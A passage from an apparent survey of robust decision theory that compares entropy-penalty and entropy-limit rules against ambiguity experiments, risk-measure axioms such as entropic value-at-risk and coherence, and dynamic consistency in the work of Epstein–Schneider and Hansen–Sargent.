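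Andrews and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameter values that make the observed data most probable, can remain optimal even for a researcher who distrusts her model. This holds in large samples, with squared error as the loss, if she uses the plain penalty or adds trust only in the expected values of the averages.

The reason is visible in the simplest case. The estimator's error, multiplied by the square root of the sample size, is roughly normal with mean zero and, say, variance 1. Under the penalty, the value of its squared error x² is

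θ log E_p[exp(x²/θ)] = −(θ/2) log(1 − 2/θ).

At θ = 4, this is 1.39, compared with 1 if she trusted the model. The adversary doubles the variance of the error but keeps its mean at zero, so requiring the mean to be right doesn't constrain him. The new loss, exp(x²/θ), is still symmetric and still increases with the size of the error, and maximum likelihood is the best large-sample method for any loss of that kind. If θ is 2 or less, however, the exponential average is infinite, so every estimator is equally bad under the plain penalty and the result gives no guidance.

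If she also trusts the variances and covariances of the averages, she can do better. The optimal method starts with the maximum likelihood estimate and adjusts it in proportion to how far the trusted averages are from what the fitted model predicts. Trusting higher moments brings no further improvement. Andrews and colleagues conclude that economists who build a full model but estimate it only from the parts they trust discard useful information, unless their distrust is extreme.

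This conclusion applies to fairly small errors in the model. The penalty rate stays fixed as the sample grows, while the relative entropy of independent observations adds up. A fixed total therefore allows each of n observations an amount proportional to 1/n. The result offers little reassurance if the model is wrong by a fixed amount per observation, because collecting more data won't shrink that error.

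She also has to choose θ. Andrews and colleagues look for methods that do reasonably well at every rate. In the case they study, an estimate based only on the trusted average has twice the variance of maximum likelihood, and simple combinations of the two estimates are never more than about 50 percent worse than the best method for the given rate.

### Ambiguity aversion and ambiguity seeking

Economists call a dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion. *Measuring ambiguity attitude* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2017) estimates θ for individuals using two surveys, with about 1,800 Dutch and 3,200 American respondents in the final analysis. Respondents chose between an urn with an unknown mix of yellow and purple balls and an urn with a known mix. The researchers adjusted the known mix until the two urns seemed equally good to the respondent. A winning ball paid 15 euros or dollars.

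The proportion of winning balls in the known urn at this point is the matching probability. If winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0, multiplier preferences imply a matching probability of

r = −θ log[½ + ½ exp(−1/θ)],

so one number gives θ without any need to measure the curvature of utility. The median was 40.6 percent in the Netherlands and 47.0 percent in the United States, which correspond to θ of about 1.3 and 4.2.

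But 22.6 percent of the Dutch respondents and 35.9 percent of the Americans were ambiguity seeking, preferring the unknown urn to one with an even mix. No positive θ fits them, because a positive θ always puts r below one half. The uncertainty aversion axiom rules out such preferences, so Baillon and colleagues drop it and prove that the other axioms still give an exponential, possibly with the opposite sign. When the sign is reversed, a person ranks acts by the maximum over q of E_q[u] − |θ| KL(q‖p), like the optimist that Grau-Moya and colleagues allow for.

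Some of this may be confusion. About 6 percent of the Dutch and 4 to 5 percent of the Americans gave matching probabilities close to 1, so they preferred the unknown urn even when almost every ball in the known urn was a winner. It is hard to see how anyone could believe that both colours were almost certain to be drawn from the unknown urn. Baillon and colleagues also kept respondents whom earlier studies had excluded, including the more than half of the Dutch sample who weren't playing for money, but report that this made almost no difference. People with more education and higher incomes were slightly closer to neutral in both countries, but the correlations were at most about 0.1.

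The surveys measure how strongly people distrust the model, but they don't test whether relative entropy is the right penalty. With only two colours, the sure-thing principle adds almost nothing to the requirement that people prefer better outcomes, and nearly any penalty could match a single number. A test would need at least three events or several stakes. The extended rule also gives each person the same attitude to ambiguity over gains and losses, because subtracting a constant from all utilities doesn't change their choices. Some experiments, however, find that people avoid ambiguity over gains and seek it over losses.

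An experiment with more outcomes poses a problem for the whole variational family. In *Ambiguity Aversion with Three Outcomes*, Chen and Schonger test a thought experiment by Mark Machina in which a person chooses between ambiguity about low outcomes and ambiguity about high ones. Suppose an urn has one red ball and two others, each black or white in unknown proportions. One act yields a utility of 1 on red, 0 on black and ½ on white. Another yields 0 on red, ½ on black and 1 on white. Both acts have an expected utility of ⅓ if neither unknown ball is white, ½ if one is, and ⅔ if both are. Anyone who first works out expected utility for each possible urn must therefore be indifferent between the acts, however she then accounts for not knowing which urn she faces.

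In three experiments, online and in the laboratory, participants preferred the ambiguity to be about low outcomes rather than being indifferent. Machina's intuition was the opposite. People who satisfied the independence axiom when the odds were known were more likely to be indifferent, so these theories may be wrong in how they treat known odds rather than unknown ones. Laeven and Stadje (2023) develop an extension in which people also distort stated probabilities before they take the worst case.

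### Is it rational to avoid unknown odds?

Many people dislike unknown odds, but they may be making a mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that anyone who treats Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would consider absurd, such as taking sunk costs into account or turning down free information.

Judging bets by their worst case can make information unwelcome. Suppose someone faces the urn with 30 black balls and 60 red or yellow ones, and considers every division of the 60 possible. She can choose a bet that pays 10 on "red or yellow", with a worst-case expected payoff of 6.67, or one that pays 10 on "black or yellow", with a worst case of 3.33. She prefers the first. Now suppose someone offers to tell her whether the ball is yellow before she chooses. If it is, she wins either way. If it isn't, she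 has to choose between red and black, and the chance of black is now anywhere from one third to one. The worst case is 3.33 for black and zero for red, so she will bet on black. She can foresee that accepting the offer therefore amounts to betting on "black or yellow", which she now values at 3.33. She would rather not be told, and would give up as much as 3.33 to avoid it.

Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* replies that the decision maker declines the information because it would lead her to make a choice she currently disapproves of, much as someone on a diet might ask a waiter not to bring the dessert menu. If she could commit now to betting on red, the information would do her no harm, so she isn't afraid of information as such. In Siniscalchi's view, a theory can't fully combine unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, consistency between plans and later choices, and decisions that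 ignore what might have happened but didn't. Which one to weaken is a matter of preference, and no general standard of rationality settles it.

This answers the charge of incoherence but not the charge of impracticality. A dieter knows why she will want dessert, whereas the gambler changes her mind only because the worst case has changed. The charge also matters more for constraint preferences than for multiplier preferences. Multiplier preferences satisfy the sure-thing principle, so a person who learns that E has happened can rank acts without considering what she would have received otherwise. They therefore avoid this conflict when the information rules out whole states. They can still face it when, as in this example, the information is about a ball and the states are the possible contents of the urn.

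Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's choices as a misapplied habit. In everyday life, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds has often arranged them in his own favour, so avoiding such bets is sensible, and people carry the habit into experiments where nobody can cheat them. In the Dutch survey, respondents could change the winning colour, which would have protected them against an urn stacked against the original one, but only 1 percent did. This suggests that few consciously suspected a stacked urn, but it doesn't rule out a habit, since people tend to leave defaults alone and may not stop to ask what they are guarding against.

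Another defence of worst-case choice starts with a person who has several reasonable models and can't choose between them. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls it objectively rational to prefer option f to option g if f has at least as high an expected utility under every model. When the models disagree about which option is better, this criterion doesn't rank them, but she still has to choose. The paper gives axioms under which the subjectively rational way to complete the ranking is to compare each option's lowest expected utility across the models. This argument supports a worst-case rule over some set of models, but gives no particular reason for that set to be an entropy ball.

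Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the usual theories fail to explain why Ellsberg's choices would be rational, but defends the idea of ambiguity. In Nehring's version of Pascal's wager, a man must choose between a secular life and one of many faiths, each with a jealous god. If a god exists, following the right faith yields 9, following the wrong one −11, and a secular life −10. If no god exists, any faith yields −1 and a secular life 0. For each faith, some reasonable probabilities favour it over a secular life. But with m equally plausible faiths, picking one at random yields −11 + 20/m on average if a god exists, so when m is more than 20, it is worse than a secular life whether or not a god exists. Nehring argues that the man should choose the secular life, because he can't justify choosing one faith without being more hopeful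 about it than he could be about all of them.

On this view, a choice is robust if she can defend it given the options available, and adding or removing options can reasonably change it. If only one of the faiths remained, the argument against choosing it would no longer apply. All the worst-case rules in this section use a fixed ranking of acts, which can't reflect this dependence on the available options. Nehring shows that requiring a fixed ranking leads back to a version of the max-min rule, and calls the resulting ambiguity aversion only "semi-rational".

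## The same rules when probabilities are known

The worst-case formulas also work when every probability is stated, as with a roulette wheel or a mortality table. The lottery becomes the reference, and the imagined adversary changes its odds. Researchers in mathematical finance have proposed using the rules this way to calculate how much capital a bank or insurer should hold against a risky position. When all the probabilities are stated, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply directly, and the penalty form and the limit form differ greatly in how well they satisfy them.

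### The penalty form is expected utility with a more curved utility function

By the variational formula, the penalty form gives a lottery L the value −θ log E_L[exp(−u/θ)]. This rises and falls with the expected value of

w = −exp(−u/θ),

so she ranks lotteries by expected utility, with w in place of u. Her preferences therefore satisfy every axiom, including independence. At θ = 1.06, the fair coin that pays 1 or 0 and a sure 0.386 both have an expected w of −0.695. Any mixture of the two has the same expected w, so she is indifferent to mixing them.

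An observer can't tell from the decision-maker's choices among lotteries whether she doubts the odds or dislikes risk. If u is the logarithm of wealth x, then w = −x^(−1/θ), which is the utility function of someone who trusts the odds and has relative risk aversion 1 + 1/θ. In QuantEcon's example with θ = 2, both the decision-maker and such a person with risk aversion of 1.5 would accept a certain consumption of 1.61 in place of an even chance of 3 or 1. Strzalecki credits Jacobson and Whittle with early versions of this observation, and *Risk Aversion and Insurance Propensity* (2023) counts multiplier preferences among the preferences that depend only on the distribution of outcomes. However, better evidence for the odds should reduce the decision-maker's doubt, while giving her no reason to change her attitude to risk.

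The limit form can also look like risk aversion, but not the same amount everywhere. *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* studies an investor with logarithmic utility who trades a stock whose average return she doubts. In the standard Black–Scholes model of stock prices, she acts like a trusting investor with relative risk aversion

1 / (1 − √(ε/ε̄)),

where ε̄ is the smallest limit at which she holds no stock at all. If ε is a quarter of ε̄, her risk aversion is 2. In a market that offers twice the expected excess return for the same volatility, ε̄ is four times as large, and the same ε gives a risk aversion of only 1.33. Someone whose caution was purely a matter of taste would have the same risk aversion in both markets.

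### The limit form is entropic value-at-risk

Ahmadi-Javid (2012), in *Entropic Value-at-Risk*, introduced a measure of how bad a random loss X is. At a level α between 0 and 1, it is

EVaR(X) = min over t > 0 of (1/t) log(E[exp(tX)]/α).

Substituting −u for X and 1/θ for t, then reversing the sign, gives the dual problem of the limit form with ε = log(1/α). Entropic value-at-risk is therefore the worst expected loss over all distributions within log(1/α) nats of the reference. At α = 1 it is the expected loss, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst possible loss. A limit of 0.1 nats corresponds to α = 0.905, and a level of 5 percent, more typical in finance, corresponds to 3 nats. (In *Entropy Based Risk Measures*, Pichler and Schlotter (2018) define α as one minus the α used here.) *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) uses this link to restate the question of how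 cautious to be as one of how many models to take seriously.

The name comes from value-at-risk, a threshold that losses exceed with probability at most α. For any positive t, the probability that X reaches x is at most E[exp(tX)]/exp(tx). Setting this bound equal to α and solving for x gives the expression in the definition, so entropic value-at-risk is the lowest such threshold obtainable from these bounds.

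The limit form is also at least as cautious as conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst α share of cases. The adversary could restrict the distribution to those cases, multiplying their probabilities by 1/α. The relative entropy would then be log(1/α), which is exactly his limit. But tilting usually lowers the expected value more. With α = 0.905, the coin is worth 0.447 under conditional value-at-risk and 0.280 under the limit form.

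In the late 1990s, Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen and colleagues proposed four conditions for a "coherent" risk measure. Stated for values rather than losses, they are:

1. A position that pays more in every state is worth at least as much.
2. Adding a sure amount adds that amount to the value.
3. Multiplying all payoffs by a positive number multiplies the value by the same number.
4. Two positions held together are worth at least the sum of their separate values.

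The limit form satisfies all four properties. Expected payoff under any one distribution has the first three, and taking the minimum over a fixed set of distributions preserves them. The fourth holds because the adversary can choose a different distribution for each position when they are evaluated separately, but must use the same one for both when they are combined. Dommel and Pichler (2020), in *Convex Risk Measures based on Divergence*, prove the same for a wide class of divergences.

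### Ordering, continuity and dominance

The limit form gives each lottery a number, so it can compare any two lotteries and its rankings never run in circles.

It also satisfies continuity when utilities are bounded. Its value is the highest of the floors from the dual problem, and each floor moves continuously with the probabilities, so a tiny change in the probabilities can't make the value drop suddenly. The convexity result proved below rules out a sudden rise. But the value changes very steeply near certainty. With a limit of 0.1 nats, the adversary can raise a one-in-a-million chance of getting 0 instead of 1 to 1.2 percent, and a one-in-a-thousand chance to 3.7 percent. He can't raise a chance of exactly zero, and *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) calls this the measure's blind spot.

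Dominance requires her to prefer one lottery to another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility and a better chance of reaching some. The limit form never ranks such a lottery lower, but it sometimes ranks the two equal. Delbaen (2015), in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, shows that a bet that pays 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise has a value of zero until a exceeds 1 − α.

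| Chance of winning 1 | Limit of 0.1 nats | Penalty of 1.06 per nat |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.033 |
| 25% | 0.078 | 0.176 |
| 50% | 0.280 | 0.386 |
| 75% | 0.543 | 0.649 |
| 99% | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

With a limit of 0.1 nats the cutoff is 9.5 percent, so she wouldn't pay anything to raise her chance of winning from 1 percent to 9 percent. She is indifferent in this way only when the worst outcome is likely enough for the adversary to make it certain within the limit. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2017), in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*, point out that entropic value-at-risk is strictly monotone for all continuous distributions, while value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk are not. The penalty form always satisfies strict dominance, because w increases with u.

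### Independence fails

Under a limit of 0.1 nats, the coin and a sure 0.28 are equally good. If a fair toss decides which of the two she gets, the resulting lottery pays 1 with probability 1/4, 0 with probability 1/4 and 0.28 with probability 1/2, and its value is about 0.237. She would therefore rather have a sure 0.25 than the mixture, even though she prefers each part of the mixture to a sure 0.25, which violates independence.

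The adversary gains from the mixture because relative entropy is an average over branches. He can't reduce the sure payment, so he uses none of his limit on that branch and has about twice as much for the coin. In the worst case, the probability of heads when she tosses the coin is 0.19, compared with 0.28 when the coin is all she has. If she has only a one in ten chance of getting the coin and otherwise receives 0.28, the probability of heads falls to about 0.02.

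The general result is that the value of a lottery is convex in its probabilities:

V(aL₁ + (1−a)L₂) ≤ aV(L₁) + (1−a)V(L₂).

To prove it, let q₁ and q₂ be the adversary's best choices against L₁ and L₂. Against the mixture, he can leave the first toss alone and use q₁ in one branch and q₂ in the other. Expected utility is then aV(L₁) + (1−a)V(L₂), which is the right-hand side. The relative entropy of this two-stage plan is

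a KL(q₁‖L₁) + (1−a) KL(q₂‖L₂) ≤ ε.

Someone who sees only the final outcome has no more evidence for telling the two distributions apart than someone who also sees which branch produced it. So the relative entropy between the distributions of final outcomes is no larger, and the plan is within the limit. The best plan within the limit against the mixture is therefore at least as damaging as this one.

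A rule's value can be convex in the lottery without violating independence. The penalty form's value is convex because it is a convex function of E_L[exp(−u/θ)], which is linear in the lottery's probabilities, but mixing equally good lotteries leaves it unchanged. The limit form violates independence because mixing equally good lotteries can strictly lower its value.

One advantage of the limit form is that it meets Green's condition for safety from exploitation, because it never ranks a mixture above both of its parts.

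The failure also resembles a departure from expected utility that Maurice Allais described in 1953. People often choose a smaller sure prize over a larger one that is only likely, then switch to the larger prize when both chances shrink in proportion. With a limit of 0.1 nats, she prefers a sure 0.65 to an 80 percent chance of 1, which is worth 0.605 to her. When both chances are halved, she prefers the 40 percent chance of 1 (worth 0.192) to a 50 percent chance of 0.65 (0.182). But when they are halved again, she switches back, preferring a 25 percent chance of 0.65 (0.050) to a 20 percent chance of 1 (0.046). So the limit form explains Allais's finding at best for some probabilities.

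### Why a trusted coin does no harm

In an Anscombe–Aumann act, mixing has the opposite effect. The adversary can alter the probabilities of the states but not the odds of the toss that mixes two acts f and g, so the mixture is worth

min over q of {a E_q[u(f)] + (1−a) E_q[u(g)]} ≥ aV(f) + (1−a)V(g).

He has to use the same q for both acts when she mixes them, whereas he can choose a different q for each in V(f) and V(g). Mixing can therefore help her, as it did when she tossed a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on.

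In the example above, let the doubtful coin be the state, and let a trusted toss decide whether she gets the coin's payoff or a sure 0.28. The adversary has 0.1 nats with which to bias the doubtful coin, whether or not its result ends up mattering, so heads still has a probability of 0.28. The mixture is worth half of 0.28 plus half of 0.28, the same as either option alone. If the rule doesn't distinguish trusted odds from doubted ones, his limit applies to the distribution of final payoffs. Biasing the doubtful coin then uses up less of the limit, because its result may not matter, so he can bias it further and the mixture is worth less than 0.28.

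### Larger stakes and more gambles

A gamble can grow because the stakes rise or because the decision maker takes on more gambles of the same kind. Let utility equal money, so that payoffs from separate gambles add up.

| | Limit of 0.1 nats | Penalty of 1.06 per nat |
|---|---|---|
| One coin that pays 1 or 0 | 0.280 | 0.386 |
| One coin that pays 10 or 0 | 2.80 | 0.735 |
| Ten independent coins that each pay 1 or 0 | 4.29 | 3.86 |

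With the limit form, the value of a gamble is proportional to its stakes. The penalty form is additive over independent gambles X and Y because the average of exp(−(X+Y)/θ) is the product of the averages of exp(−X/θ) and exp(−Y/θ), and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, find every rule with this additivity. They consider rules that give each bounded gamble a number depending only on its distribution, give a sure amount its own value, and respect dominance. They prove that such a rule is additive over independent gambles exactly when it is a weighted average of the values

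K_a(X) = (1/a) log E[exp(aX)],

where a can take any value, including its limits. K₀ is the mean, and K at minus and plus infinity is the worst and best outcome. The penalty form is K_a at a = −1/θ.

The main step of the proof shows that X must be worth at least as much as Y if K_a(X) > K_a(Y) for every a, even when X doesn't dominate Y. Mu and colleagues give an example in which X pays 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, while Y is spread evenly between −0.6 and 0.4. X doesn't dominate Y, because it has a smaller chance of paying more than zero. But if an independent gamble Z that wins or loses 0.2 with equal chances is added to each, X + Z dominates Y + Z. An additive rule that respects dominance must then value X at least as highly as Y, since the value of Z cancels. They prove that a suitable Z exists whenever K_a(X) > K_a(Y) for every a. The value of a gamble therefore depends only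 on its K_a values, and additivity makes that dependence linear, which gives a weighted average.

Averages that combine several values of a violate independence. Among rules that are continuous in the probabilities, only a single K_a with finite a satisfies both independence and additivity. A cautious decision-maker who wants both must therefore use the penalty form or the plain mean, and only the mean is also proportional. Multiplying a gamble by 10 turns K_a into 10 times K at 10a, so a proportional rule has to put all its weight on values of a that are unchanged when multiplied by 10. Those are zero and plus or minus infinity, which leaves only averages of the mean, the worst outcome and the best. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) shows that requiring additivity for dependent gambles leaves only the mean.

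Because values are not additive under the limit form, an unrelated risk can make her more willing to gamble. She turns down the coin for a sure 0.3, since the coin is worth 0.280. Then she learns that she also faces an unrelated gamble that wins or loses 5 with equal chances. The adversary now does more damage by using most of his 0.1 nats on the larger gamble, so taking the coin adds 0.488 to the total value and she prefers it to the sure 0.3. Under the penalty form, an independent background risk never changes her choice.

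It gets worse if she makes two decisions separately.

1. She chooses between a sure 0.3 and the coin, and takes the sure 0.3.
2. She chooses between the gamble that wins or loses 5, worth −2.20, and one that pays 5.6, 4.6, −4.4 or −5.4 with equal probabilities, worth −2.11. She takes the second.

Together her choices pay 5.9, 4.9, −4.1 or −5.1. The two options she rejected would have paid 6, 5, −4 or −5 with the same probabilities, 0.1 more in every case. Assuming continuity and that a sure gain is always welcome, Mu and colleagues prove that separate choices over independent gambles avoid such results only if every choice follows the same monotone additive rule. In their example, one bank employee trades futures and another insures the building. They needn't talk to each other if both use the penalty form with the same θ, but they must under the limit form.

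Additivity has its own drawback for insurers. If every policy is an independent risk, the penalty form requires the same premium per policy for a million policies as for one. Föllmer and Knispel (2011) find in *Convex Capital Requirements for Large Portfolios* that under the limit form the premium per policy falls towards the expected claim, exceeding it by about σ√(2ε/n) for n policies. This agrees with ordinary ideas about diversification, but it depends on keeping ε fixed for the whole portfolio. With a million policies, the insurer then allows for an average error of only a millionth of ε in each, although a mortality table that is wrong is probably wrong for all of them. If the limit were instead 0.1 nats per policy, pooling would not lower the premium per policy, just as under the penalty form.

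Proportionality is hard to defend for large stakes. A coin that wins 1.5 or loses 0.5 is worth 0.06 under the limit form, so she accepts it, along with a version a million times larger. With the penalty, she accepts the small bet but rejects one ten times larger. Föllmer and Weber, in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, consider coherence less compelling than the weaker requirement that diversification shouldn't increase measured risk, because a coherent rule that accepts a position has to accept every multiple of it. *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage* (2022) cites evidence that people become more risk averse when losses are large. It also warns that a regulator using a proportional measure can't be sure of stopping traders from scaling up without bound, unless the measure is as strict as one based only on the worst outcome. According to Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues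 (2026), in *The Risk Quadrangle in Optimization*, many researchers have dropped the proportionality condition.

### Should anyone doubt stated odds?

The obvious objection is that applying these rules to known probabilities confuses ambiguity with risk. The worst-case rules are meant for people who don't know the right model, which isn't the position of someone watching a fair coin being tossed. Doubting known odds also means the rules no longer explain why people prefer Ellsberg's known urn, which is their best-known success. If the adversary can distort the known urn's probabilities too, the limit form values a bet on either urn at 0.280, so the decision maker has no reason to prefer the known one.

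*Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures* (2024) makes the distinction precise with models in which some sources of uncertainty are free of doubt. For gambles on those sources, the max-min and variational rules reduce to expected utility. A max-min decision-maker who values bets from every source by their reference probabilities alone has no ambiguity at all. *Asymptotic Analysis of Risk Premia Under Linear Risk Sharing* (2021) uses economists' term for the max-min rule applied to stated odds, calling such preferences "probabilistically sophisticated", which means that they depend on acts only through the probabilities of their outcomes. Under this interpretation the limit form is a theory of attitudes to risk, and its adversary is only a way of writing the formula. It then has to be judged against other theories of risk attitudes, and one mark against it is that it ignores any chance of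 winning below 9.5 percent.

Defenders reply that most stated probabilities, such as a bank's probability of default or a chance of rain, are also estimates from models. Breuer and Csiszár measure this model risk by the worst expected payoff over nearby distributions. Föllmer and Knispel note in their survey *Convex Risk Measures* that the Turner Review, the British regulator's report on the 2008 financial crisis, criticised banks for relying too heavily on a single probabilistic model.

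This is a good reason to doubt a bank's numbers, but a weaker reason to apply the limit form to the final distribution of payoffs. If the bank doubts its default model, it can treat the defaults as the states, put the limit on their probabilities, and leave known odds unchanged. It would then have no reason to distrust a coin more just because the coin might never be tossed. It could also value two positions with the same stated distribution differently if one depends on a well-tested mortality table and the other on a credit model with three years of data.

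## Decisions over time

Many decisions come in stages. An investor who distrusts her forecast today will see some of next month's returns and then choose again. Whether she keeps to her plans depends on how relative entropy adds up from one stage to the next.

### The chain rule

Suppose that x happens first and y afterwards. Each joint probability is the probability of x times the probability of y given x, so the logarithm of the likelihood ratio splits into a part for each stage. Averaging the two parts under q gives the chain rule, which extends the earlier split between an event and its complement to any first stage:

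KL(q‖p) = KL(q₁‖p₁) + Σ q₁(x) KL(q(·|x)‖p(·|x)),

where q₁ and p₁ are the distributions of x alone. Take two fair tosses as the reference. If the first coin lands heads with probability 0.4, and the second with probability 0.28 after heads and 0.5 after tails, the relative entropy is 0.020 + 0.4 × 0.1, or about 0.06 nats. The weights come from q, not p, so a large departure adds little to the total if it follows an event that q makes unlikely.

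### Why the penalty form keeps to its plans

Under the penalty form, one can solve the adversary's problem backwards. Let V(x) be the lowest total of expected utility and penalty that he can reach after x. By the chain rule, the penalty on his later departures carries the same weight q₁(x) as the utility that follows x, so his problem at the start is

V₀ = min over q₁ of {Σ q₁(x) V(x) + θ KL(q₁‖p₁)} = −θ log Σ p₁(x) exp(−V(x)/θ).

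This is the penalty form again, with V(x) in place of utility. V₀ rises whenever any V(x) rises, so the rule is dynamically consistent, meaning that the option that will look best after x is also the one to plan for now.

For example, suppose a fair coin is tossed twice, and someone receives 1 if the first toss lands tails. If it lands heads, she chooses between a sure 0.3 and a bet that pays 1 if the second toss lands heads. At θ = 1.06, the bet is worth 0.386 after heads, so she takes it. Before the first toss, the plan to bet is worth 0.649 and the plan to take the sure amount is worth 0.593. A different payoff after tails would change both values but not their order.

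*Dynamic risk measures* (2010), which studies penalty rates that vary with time and information, shows that the rate has to stay the same. If θ fell to 0.5 after the first toss, the bet would then be worth only 0.283, and she would drop her plan and take the 0.3.

When payoffs arrive at several dates, Christensen (2019), in *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers*, writes the recursion as

V_t = U_t − βθ log E[exp(−V_{t+1}/θ)],

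where U_t is utility in the current period, β is a discount factor below 1, and the average uses the reference model. The adversary now tilts probability towards events that damage all her later prospects, not just the next payoff. Discounting also gives her a taste for early news. With β = 0.9 and θ = 1.06, a coin that pays 1 or 0 at date 2 is worth 0.322 today if the toss takes place at date 1, and 0.313 if it takes place at date 2.

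Over long horizons, the penalty form has the drawback that it doesn't limit the total relative entropy the adversary can use. If the decision maker receives 1 for each head in a hundred tosses, the adversary lowers the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.28 on every toss, for a total of 10 nats. A hundred tosses would usually be enough to distinguish such a coin from a fair one. A decision maker who fears only models that her data can't rule out will therefore prefer to limit the total.

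### What a single limit allows later

Suppose the total for both tosses is at most ε. Let π be the probability of heads on the first toss, and let k be the relative entropy of the second toss after heads. The adversary saves entropy by leaving the second toss fair after tails, so he needs

KL(π‖½) + πk ≤ ε,

where KL(π‖½) is the relative entropy of the first toss. Minimising the left side over π is a penalty problem with θ = 1, and by the variational formula the minimum is −log(½ + ½e^(−k)). The adversary can therefore reach any k up to

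−log(2e^(−ε) − 1).

At ε = 0.1, the relative entropy of the second toss after heads can reach 0.211 nats, more than twice the limit on the whole experiment. This is possible because lowering the probability of a first head to 0.447 makes a departure after heads count for less in the total. Once heads has come up, that probability no longer matters to the decision maker, but she still faces models in which the second toss lands heads with a probability as low as 0.187.

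The bound becomes infinite at ε = log 2, so at that value and above, the limit doesn't restrict the second stage, whatever happens in it. For a fair second toss, the restriction disappears at a smaller ε, log(4/3) (about 0.288 nats), which is the relative entropy of ruling out one of four equally likely sequences.

In the game above, with a limit of 0.1 nats, she abandons her plan whichever way she treats the limit after the first toss.

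| | Start: plan to bet | Start: plan to take 0.3 | After heads: bet | After heads: sure amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1.06 per nat | 0.649 | 0.593 | 0.386 | 0.3 |
| Limit of 0.1 nats, same models updated | 0.543 | 0.496 | 0.187 | 0.3 |
| Limit of 0.1 nats, renewed after heads | 0.543 | 0.496 | 0.280 | 0.3 |

At the start, the sure amount looks poor because the adversary can use all 0.1 nats on the first toss and raise the probability of heads to 0.72. Against the plan to bet, the adversary has to divide the 0.1 nats between two tosses. After heads, the first toss no longer matters, so the bet loses that advantage.

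### Sets of models that recombine

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, treat consistency as an axiom. If two plans agree up to now, and one will be at least as good as the other whatever happens next, then it is at least as good now. They combine this with the max-min axioms at every date and some milder conditions, and prove that the set of models must be rectangular. A set is rectangular if taking the first stage from any model in it, and the continuation after each first-stage result from any model in it, always gives a model that is also in the set. The adversary's choice after one first-stage result then doesn't limit his choices anywhere else, so the decision maker can work backwards one step at a time, updating each model by Bayes' rule.

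Epstein and Schneider admit that this can conflict with sensible choices. In their version of Ellsberg's three-colour urn, 30 balls are red and 60 are blue or green, and she puts the probability of blue between 1/6 and 1/2. A bet on "blue or green" wins with probability 2/3, while a bet on "red or green" has a worst-case probability of 1/2, so she prefers "blue or green". If she will learn at an intermediate date whether the ball is green, the smallest rectangular set that contains her models lowers the worst case for "blue or green" to 4/9 and leaves the worst case for "red or green" at 1/2, which reverses her preference.

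An entropy ball isn't rectangular. With two tosses and a limit of 0.1 nats, the ball contains a model with a first-toss departure of 0.1 and others with second-toss departures of 0.211. A model that recombines them can have all these departures, for a total of 0.311, which is above the limit. Epstein and Schneider suggest enlarging the ball until it is rectangular. They distinguish the models the decision maker considers possible from the set that represents her choices, which also reflects her backward reasoning. They know of no sensible choice that the enlargement would rule out.

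Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, reply that the enlarged set can be far too big. They prove that it places no restriction on what follows an event whose reference probability is below 1 − exp(−ε), which is about 0.095 when ε is 0.1. Every particular history becomes that unlikely after enough tosses. With fair coins and the same ε, the set already allows any probability of heads on the fourth toss after a given sequence of three, because ruling out one of the 16 sequences of four tosses has a relative entropy of only log(16/15), or 0.065 nats.

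If a decision maker receives 1 for each head in a hundred tosses, her worst-case expected payoff over the original ball is 47.8. Over the enlarged set it is about 0.5, because the probability of heads can fall to 0.28 on the first toss, 0.19 on the second, 0.06 on the third and zero on all the rest. In Hansen and Sargent's continuous-time model, the problem arises for every ε. A distortion of any size adds almost no relative entropy if it is brief enough, so the enlarged set includes every distortion they consider, at every date. A decision maker who used this set would guard against models that she does not find credible.

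Another way to get a rectangular set is to limit each step separately. With 0.1 nats per toss, planning to bet in the two-toss game is worth 0.482 at the start, and planning to take the sure amount is worth 0.496. She therefore plans to take the 0.3, and does. Hansen and Sargent object in *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?* (2001) that someone has to choose a limit for every date and circumstance, and that realistic errors in a forecasting model often call for limits that vary with the state of the economy. Separate limits also prevent the adversary from using the whole allowance on one toss. At 0.001 nats per toss, a hundred bets on heads are again worth 47.8 in total, but a bet on any single toss is worth 0.478, compared with 0.280 when he can use all 0.1 nats on it.

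### Carrying the remaining entropy forward

Hansen and Sargent's own repair, in their 2001 paper, keeps the original ball and changes how she reconsiders. By the chain rule, the adversary's limit works like a budget. He uses some of it on the first stage and assigns an amount r(x) to each possible result, subject to

KL(q₁‖p₁) + Σ q₁(x) r(x) ≤ ε.

They call r(x) continuation entropy. Once x happens, she considers only departures of up to r(x) from then on. The adversary can still rearrange the probabilities of future events, but he can't change the probability of an event that has already happened. He obtained 0.211 nats after heads by making that kind of change.

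Suppose she can also divide her stake in the two-toss game between the bet and the sure amount. The best plan at the start puts 84 percent on the bet and is worth 0.544. In the worst case for this plan, the first toss lands heads with probability 0.65. That uses 0.046 nats and leaves 0.082 nats after heads and none after tails. With 0.082 nats left, the bet is worth 0.3, the same as the sure amount, so she has no reason to change the division. If she reset the limit to 0.1 nats at that point, she would drop the bet.

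This works only if it doesn't matter whether she or the adversary moves first, as Hansen and Sargent assume. The assumption can fail when she can't divide her stake. If she has to choose all or nothing, she plans to bet. The worst case for that plan leaves 0.096 nats after heads, and the bet is then worth only 0.284, so she switches to the sure 0.3.

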